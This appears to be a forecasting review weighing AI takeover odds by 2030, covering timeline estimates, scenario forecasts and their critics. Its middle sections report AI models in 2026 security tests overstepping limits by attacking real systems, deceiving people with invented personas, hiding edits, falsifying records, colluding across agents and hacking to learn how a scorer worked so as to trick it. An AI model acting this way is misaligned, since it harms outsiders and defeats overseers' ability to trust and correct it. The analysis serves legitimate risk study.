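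The answer depends heavily on today's uplift. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up in an internal survey in April 2026, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which would delay it to between spring 2029 and spring 2030. METR thinks its result is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff surveys are not much more reliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one that Anthropic had cited in a risk report, and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

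The three forecasters' overall median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming developers go as fast as they can. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the report that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8). That would put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, after more than a year behind it.

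All six now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. On the same assumption, the six also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. By contrast, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave answers in the spring that implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

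Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which give different dates for the SAR.

| Method | What it extends or assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate at which AI has improved at judging what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports | Growth in the speed-up that staff say they get from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
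| Uplift per index point | The growing effect of each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | A software intelligence explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Only simulated runs that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the dates fall within a year of each other, but the methods are not independent. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest influence on their forecasts, and the automation figures come from Anthropic too. An unusual year at one company, or a flaw in how it measures its models, could bias the results of several methods in the same direction.

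The February 2027 date deserves particular caution because it comes from a small, unusually fast minority of simulated runs. Before the report, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. The forecasters got the new date by keeping only the runs that matched this speed-up. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

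A measurement that a model considered so unlikely might mean that the model was wrong, but the measurement could also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and thought METR would report about this result 60% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The forecaster should then believe in it with a probability of

(0.04 × 0.6) ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

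Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had predicted progress that was too slow, and they call their explanations for the error highly preliminary. Someone who trusted the old model more, or the redacted evidence less, could reasonably have revised the forecast much less.

METR's range for the speedup in Anthropic's progress runs from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. If AI caused 80% of the speedup, its contribution at the low end would be a factor of about 1.23. Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year, so the speedup would be mostly unsurprising. At the high end, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 2.4, and even the new dates might be too late.

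### From faster research to a takeover

All these measurements concern the first step of a takeover forecast, the chance that sufficiently capable AI exists by 2030. They are good evidence that AI is improving fast at tasks with clear answers and that it speeds up research in at least one leading company. They make a very low estimate of that chance hard to defend. The evidence that AI will soon replace researchers altogether is weaker, because AI did badly on the tests that needed judgement and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that take a few hours.

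Two forecasters who agree on how fast AI is progressing can still differ by a factor of 20 or more on the probability of a takeover, because they disagree about whether such AI would seek power and whether it would succeed. METR's time horizons don't measure whether an AI would want to take over, or how close it is to being able to. An AI in METR's tests has no opponents, and nobody changes the task halfway through to stop it. To take over, an AI would have to persuade or defeat people who were trying to stop it, with few chances to practise.

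METR treats research speed and danger as separate questions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. *AI 2027* also separates the questions. Its two endings share the same AI progress until the autumn of 2027 and diverge when the committee decides what to do about a system that may be deceiving it.

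## How AI models have behaved in tests and incidents

The second factor in a takeover forecast is the chance that sufficiently capable AI would seek power against human wishes. Much of the argument about this is theoretical and concerns whether power helps with almost any goal, as Carlsmith's premises assume. In 2026, forecasters also got evidence when AI models under test broke into real companies' systems and tried to deceive real people, although nobody had asked them to do either.

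These incidents happened during security exercises in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. To measure the most the model can do, testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking. The models were supposed to attack only the practice target, but they attacked outsiders, and often kept going when they had good reason to stop.

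### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI disclosed an incident in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs, according to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found a fourth in August. In all four, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

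Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company with a similar name for its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it copied user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into strangers' accounts after concluding that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it gained to enter a security company's database.

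Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to conclude that the targets were real. The research model originally stopped its attack once it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.

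The company concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue. It found no attempt to hide anything from the testers, no cooperation between copies and no aim beyond the assigned task. OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which an outside tester told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but an error gave them a connection.

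### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident involved about 1,200 AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with each agent supposedly isolated from the others. Each agent had instructions to use one particular weakness in its target, and any other route would count as a failure. This was probably impossible for many tasks, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898.

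Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had done it. Most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer did not make that check, so days of hacking did not improve the agents' results.

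Unlike the models in Anthropic's four cases, these agents tried to hide what they had done. At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators read showed a clear interest in falsifying those records. About 7% of the records contained false entries, although the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, notes that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That is only partly reassuring, because a record falsified to fool a scorer would also mislead a person who read it.

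Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Others gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. This behaviour is the closest thing in the 2026 incidents to seeking power as a means to other ends. Many agents recognised that the attack was wrong. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, paused, and resumed when another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

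OpenAI blamed the incident on reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the developer did not intend), persistence on apparently impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at the company. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

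### The British test and its replay

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately opened the internet connection and had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs. The tenth involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

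In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Here the model directed its deception at real people, so Anthropic's finding of no concealment in its own four cases does not apply to the model's behaviour in general. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the model to have shown severe overreach and dishonesty. AISI nevertheless concluded that the model did all of this to complete the exercise. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. In some runs a faulty prompt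 made the exercise look unsolvable by permitted means, but the misconduct also occurred in runs where the model had everything it needed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published by AISI researchers in October, tested whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. The researchers replayed the episode from just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator generated the response to every action, so nobody could be harmed.

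With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually responded, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would hurt someone. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

This is strong evidence against an honest mistake, because the model could draw the right conclusion when asked but did not act on it. Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models in this part of the study, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause real harm. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm.

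### Whether newer models behave better

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, was the newest Claude model in the comparison, and the researchers had no attacking runs from it to analyse. Anthropic's simulations also show improvement. In a scenario modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In another scenario, which tempted models to break out of a restricted environment, the rates were 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Claude Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1.

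Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it found that more alignment training reduced such reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement. If so, this would support the view that developers will fix these problems as they appear.

However, models increasingly recognise tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it noticed more often that someone might be testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. Awareness can also make a model look worse. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's main scenario, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. A model that attacks only when nobody real can suffer would be much less dangerous than the 82%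 suggests.

But Mythos 5 also attacked real systems while insisting they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

### Training models to please the grader

Reinforcement learning is one possible cause of this behavior, though the incidents cannot show how it developed. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Christiano worries that this teaches models to pursue high scores instead of helping people.

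A model can optimize for a high score without seeking power, and if people grade it carefully, it may do exactly what they intend. It becomes dangerous when it can get a better score by controlling the grading than by doing the work. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to raise their scores this way. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them.

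Anthropic has some experimental evidence of this link. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of its ordinary models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The researchers made the attack easy on purpose, so the simulation tested willingness to attack rather than skill.

The variety of training environments (the kinds of task a model practises on) might matter too. Suppose a developer can run only 1,000 rounds of training. If the rounds are split evenly over ten environments, the model can practise a trick that works in only one of them about 100 times, but if they are split over 1,000 environments, it can practise that trick only once. In both cases, a habit of working out what the grader wants can be rewarded in all 1,000 rounds.

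Developers who broaden training to make models more useful might therefore also make them more likely to pursue high scores. But broader training might also reward careful helpfulness across all tasks, and this argument doesn't show how likely a finished model is to seek power.

### Recklessness or the beginnings of power-seeking

On one reading, the incidents are early signs of AI that pursues its goals regardless of the effect on people. The models deceived strangers, gathered access they might need later and recruited other agents without being told to. Many had recognised the ethical objections and continued. An AI with these habits would be dangerous if its task were easier to finish with people out of the way, even if it didn't hate anyone or want to rule.

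The other reading is that testers told models to hack, gave some of them impossible tasks, removed the usual safeguards and left a gap in containment. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, called the Hugging Face breach more of a containment story than an attacker story. He wrote this in July, before the replays showed that the models' stated beliefs explained little of their behavior, but better containment would still have prevented the harm.

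How often models misbehaved varied with the conditions, which supports this second reading. Anthropic's first three cases came from six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500, whereas Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one in five runs in the British test. These figures don't measure the same thing, because many of the 141,000 runs probably offered no real opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI also found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise systems during this kind of test when run with the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT.

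Recklessness describes what happened better than power-seeking does, since even the agents working for the group were trying to pass a test. But recklessness is still a concern, because the agents sought access for its usefulness, which is how power-seeking would begin according to the theory. Much of the risk therefore depends on the tasks people give to more capable AI. A model in a capture-the-flag exercise has no use for the passwords it stole once the exercise ends, but one told to maximise a company's profits for ten years might always have a use for more power.

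### How far the incidents should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much someone should change their mind. Let S be the claim that AI capable of a takeover, if it exists by 2030, would seek power against human wishes. Then

odds of S after the incidents = odds of S before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that S is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing such incidents if S is true divided by the probability of seeing them if S is false.

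Suppose a worried forecaster gave S a 40% probability before July 2026, which is odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. The forecaster thinks incidents like these had a 60% chance of happening by now if S is true and a 20% chance if S is false, which is a ratio of 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives new odds of 2, or a probability of 67%.

A sceptic starts at 5% and thinks almost any capable model would misbehave in tests like these, so they put the two chances at 90% and 75%. The ratio is 1.2, which raises the probability only to 6%. All these numbers are invented, but people on each side might defend something like them.

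| Starting probability | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 6% |
| 5% | 3 | 14% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 44% |
| 40% | 3 | 67% |

The two forecasters disagree mainly about how surprising the incidents would be if S were false. The replay makes it unlikely that the models made an honest mistake. But it resolves less of the disagreement than it seems to, because the sceptic can accept that the models were reckless and still doubt that more capable AI would seek power.

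The sceptic and the worried forecaster would remain far apart even if they agreed completely about the evidence. If both used a likelihood ratio of 3, the sceptic would reach 14% and the worried forecaster 67%, and the gap would grow from 35 percentage points to 53.

The incidents raise a takeover forecast by less than the headlines might suggest. With the other two factors unchanged, the worried forecaster's probability of takeover rises by two-thirds and the sceptic's by about a fifth. If a forecaster already gave S a probability above 50%, the incidents cannot double their forecast, because that probability cannot exceed 100%.

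Counting each incident separately would exaggerate the effect. If the sceptic applied a ratio of 3 to each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and British incidents, the combined ratio would be 27 and the probability would rise from 5% to 59%. That would be right only if the incidents were independent given S or its absence. But they involved similar exercises and similarly trained models, and Mythos 5 was responsible for the worst behaviour in two of them, so learning of one should have made the others less surprising.

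### Why the lack of a takeover attempt is weak evidence

No model in these incidents tried to take over, but that hardly lowers the probability that a stronger one would. As Carlsmith pointed out, a misaligned AI might behave well until seizing power was worth the risk. Suppose there was a 2% chance that some model would have made an obvious attempt by now if S is true, and no chance if S is false. The likelihood ratio for seeing no attempt is then 0.98, which lowers the worried forecaster's original 40% to 39.5%.

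Good behaviour in tests has a similar weakness, because a model that is waiting for a better opportunity to resist human control may pass them too, especially if it can recognise a test. A model would show stronger evidence of power-seeking if it kept acquiring access after finishing its task, or resisted people's attempts to remove access it didn't need for the task.

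## Scenario-based forecasts and their critics

Some forecasters estimate the chance of a takeover by imagining how one might develop from today's AI and judging how plausible that scenario is. The most prominent recent forecast of this kind is Paul Christiano's, from November 2026. His critics doubt that AI research will speed up as much as he expects, or that very capable AI would quickly become powerful. A deliberate slowdown could greatly change the estimates, but the delays companies have accepted so far are too short to do so.

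### Christiano's numbers and their conditions

Christiano gave his estimates in three evening lectures in Toronto and in his interview with Patel, published a few days later.

| Event | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One year | Developers do not slow down | About 1 in 3 |
| Takeover | One year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Takeover | One year | Full speed, with no precautions that cause much delay | Significantly above 10% |
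| Takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | About 1 in 2 |

The three-year estimate runs to November 2029, so his figure for the end of 2030 should be higher. Suppose the risk at full speed is 15% in the first year. To reach 50% after three years, the risk must then be about 23% in each of the next two. If it stayed at that level, the cumulative risk would be about 63% by the end of 2030.

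"Nearer 10% than 1%" could mean anything above 5.5% if measured by difference, or anything above about 3% if measured by ratio. The second reading would include even the 4% that Christiano gave in September. He was clearly more worried in November, but the phrase is too vague to calculate by how much.

The one-year figures also show that he is worried about more than speed. Suppose that only superintelligence could take over, and that developers at full speed have a one-in-three chance of building it within a year. A takeover risk above 10% then means that superintelligence would take over within that same year in more than 30% of the cases where it is built.

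Some news reports changed the conditions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) makes the three-year figure conditional on companies failing to take "proactive steps". In the lecture, as Wells reports it, the condition was only about speed. A company could take many proactive steps, such as hiring more safety researchers, without slowing down. Christiano hoped that governments would intervene and that the true risk was therefore lower, but he said it would remain exceptionally high even then, without giving a number.

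He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The subtitle of Wells's article restates this as the stronger claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". If AI has a 30% chance of killing someone and no other cause has more than 25%, AI is the most likely cause, but that person will probably die of something else.

### Why he expects it so soon

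Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is taking over the work of improving AI. In the second lecture, he argued that AI-driven advances in mathematics during October 2026 had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning had a month like that. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but also attracts far more money and attention. Christiano sees no evidence that progress will slow within four years.

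A computer can check a proof almost at once, whereas testing a new training method may require an expensive experiment. AI's progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can suddenly become productive in a difficult field, but weaker evidence that AI research will be next.

Christiano also worried that training teaches models to pursue high scores instead of helping people, and cited the British test in which a model invented people to support its malicious code. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosted the lectures, said that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton compared people overseeing a much more intelligent AI to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

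Christiano expects that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so developers will have to rely on AI to check other AI. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks that better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving.

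Several approaches together might do better than any one of them. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working, and their failures were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.6³). But the methods might well fail together, for example because they all rely on AI systems that are hiding their mistakes.

Weak security makes the problem worse by making it more dangerous to slow down later. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a company builds a very powerful AI and stops because it sees signs of danger, a rival that has stolen the model or the methods can carry on. Constantin reports that Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they have fixed their security,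 which he thinks would take months, possibly six to twelve. He also doubts that companies and governments assess risk well enough to notice in time that something is going wrong.

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines the takeover that Christiano has in mind, in which a group of AI agents gains effective control of the company that built them and spreads beyond it. Vast numbers of copies then take over the internet-based systems that society depends on, and finally overthrow the government.

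Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. This supports the forecast in one way, because Christiano did not invent the argument to fit this year's news. It also means that the recent increase in his estimate depends heavily on evidence about speed. He attributed his change of mind to the mathematical results and to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Neither is evidence that an AI could get from controlling a company's computers to defeating a government, the step furthest from anything people have observed.

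### Other individual forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author on *AI 2027*, is about as worried as Christiano. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

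Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, shares much of the reasoning but gives lower odds for the coming year. He thinks it is unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research that year at somewhat under 50%, and warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible. He also thinks that many of those who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because the companies had already described how fast they were moving.

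Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 4% a year, or 16% over four years. Ryan Greenblatt expects that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of the people then alive will die. If both estimates are right, a randomly chosen person has about a one-in-six chance of being killed as a result of a takeover within the next ten years.

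Hinton's published figures are for extinction or an "existential threat". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%, without giving a deadline. The two statements show how much a person's number can depend on the question and the audience.

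Bensinger and his co-authors, most of whom are associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. For people who hold this view, the probability of an AI takeover by 2030 depends almost entirely on whether superintelligence arrives by then.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed the best-known alternative to these scenarios. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent agents. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both the hopeful and the fearful pictures of AI as something like a separate species. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025)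 explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades, even if laboratories make rapid progress, partly because adoption is slow. A new AI method becomes useful only after someone has built it into a product, and the product changes society only after organisations have reorganised their work around it. Hospitals, power companies and armies adopt new technology slowly because their mistakes can do serious harm.

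In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. They argue that people became powerful mainly by building tools and institutions, since human brains have changed little in thousands of years. An AI may be better than people at almost every mental task and still have little power if it needs permission to spend money, run machines or give orders. People will also have AI tools of their own, so the relevant contest is between a rogue AI and people who use AI.

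Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt a takeover by 2030 in particular. Four years is a short time for governments and industries to hand over enough control for an AI to run a country. The argument is weaker against the early part of Christiano's scenario, because an AI company can use its own newest model as soon as it exists. A rogue AI might also take access that nobody gave it, as the agents did on a small scale in the 2026 incidents. Slow adoption offers the most protection at the end of the scenario, where an AI would need to control factories, power stations and soldiers.

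Narayanan replied more directly to the idea of an intelligence explosion when Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI now does. He argued that people were treating several achievements as one. Handing a task to AI does not mean the AI can complete it alone, and automating many tasks does not automate the whole process they belong to. Even a fully automated process may not produce faster progress.

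Narayanan's evidence comes from programming. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode, and software engineers to become obsolete, once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since roughly reached that point. They release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. Narayanan expects research to go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify clearly and people doing the remaining work, which is hard to specify but still necessary.

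He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI might make this worse if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas, but he thinks it is too early to tell whether this will affect AI companies.

Narayanan thinks AI's dependence on people also helps to keep it under control. People do not need to check every task, as long as they are involved at enough points to understand and correct the process. But he accepts that this could fail if AI systems built their successors without any human involvement, and he thinks this closed loop is a better target for regulation than superintelligence itself.

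This concession brings Narayanan closer to Christiano, since both regard AI research without people as dangerous. They disagree about whether it is coming soon, and whether people who remain involved will still understand enough to intervene. The programming example supports Narayanan on timing, but it comes from an industry where customers, managers and old software all slow change. An AI company trying to improve its training algorithm faces fewer of these obstacles.

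### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, considered whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that causing extinction would be immensely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world, but they could not rule it out.

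RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* identifies four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, deceive or persuade people, and keep operating without people to maintain its machines. The list is useful because a forecaster can look for evidence of each item separately.

Only two of the RAND study's four requirements for extinction apply fully to a takeover. An AI that ruled living people would not have to want them dead, and could make them maintain its machines. It would still need to deceive people and to control physical systems, at least indirectly through people who obeyed it. The study is therefore a strong reason to give extinction by 2030 a much lower probability than takeover by 2030, but only a moderate reason to think takeover itself is unlikely. A takeover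 also has its own difficulty, because the AI would have to keep controlling billions of people who might resist.

### The sceptics of November 2026

Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of AI research separates efficiency from capability, at first largely accepted METR's conclusions about Anthropic but was more doubtful two weeks later. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and does not show that automated research would lead to superintelligence. An AI that matched the best AI researchers might still lack the data to become excellent at law, medicine or war. METR's evidence therefore gives people who already expected progress to stall at that point no reason to change their minds.

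He also questions how much AI has sped up the research. METR ruled out computing power for training as a large part of the explanation, but not computing power for experiments. Companies have good reason to buy more computing power for experiments when AI makes their researchers more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, if this computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any additional help from AI.

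Tadepalli then tests whether the speed-ups researchers report are believable. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff said the latest model made their work up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

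The check is persuasive evidence against a sevenfold speed-up, but 1.3 probably underestimates AI's total contribution, because OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, rather than with no AI. Tadepalli himself expects the true effect to be slightly larger than the survey implies.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) notes that METR's partly redacted report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock-market launch, for which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic did have a financial interest in seeming close to something extraordinary. That is a good reason to want the redacted evidence published, but it does not show that METR's estimate is wrong.

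Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, answered Christiano's scenario in the conversation with Kokotajlo. He doubts that AI can keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. In Patel's account of the debate, Erdil puts the chance of explosive self-improvement within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

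These two forecasters are much closer to each other than to those with the lowest estimates. If both thought that one explosion in four would lead to a takeover by late 2029, Erdil's figures would imply a takeover risk of 2.5–5% by then, and Kokotajlo's at least 12.5%. In practice they would differ more, because they also disagree about how a powerful AI would treat people and how much to infer from current models mostly seeming nice. But even Erdil, a prominent sceptic about the explosion, would need to be very confident that people could control one to reach a risk of one in a million.

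### Replies to the sceptics

Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's model of the software feedback loop, accepts part of the sceptics' case. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he distinguishes two claims that people often combine. He now thinks AI is much more likely to fully automate AI research soon, but that this is only moderately more likely to cause an intelligence explosion, which he calls far from inevitable.

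He argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. If a shortage of computing power for experiments kept extra research labour from having much effect, AI assistance could not have doubled the pace. The shortage could still become serious later.

This reply depends on a point that Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic also greatly increased its computing power for experiments, it has not shown that extra labour alone can produce a doubling, and a strong bottleneck remains possible. Outsiders do not have data on how Anthropic's experimental computing power has grown, which would do a lot to settle the disagreement.

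Kokotajlo responds to the objection about data by arguing that current weaknesses, such as needing far more examples than people do, will disappear fairly quickly once AI is doing the research. That is possible, because AI systems doing research could discover an algorithm that learns from fewer examples. But whether they will is still in dispute, since nobody has yet seen automated research remove such a weakness.

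Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with sceptics about present-day AI. One reader who uses AI at work every day told him that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he had argued for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn makes it less productive. His forecast is therefore compatible with disappointing results in ordinary offices, as long as AI is good enough at improving AI.

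Cotra calculates that if the recent acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli cites Google DeepMind as evidence that the acceleration is not yet decisively self-reinforcing. Its latest public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although it reports less automation of research than METR described at Anthropic. If AI assistance were already the main source of progress, the companies with the best internal models should be widening their lead. Tadepalli acknowledges that they may be doing so in private.

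### What a slowdown would do to the forecasts

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can use the six weeks to improve its training methods.

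A rule that applies to every new model would have a larger effect. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Lifland expects that if developers did this throughout a takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Under the generous assumptions that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimated delays are medians of wide ranges.

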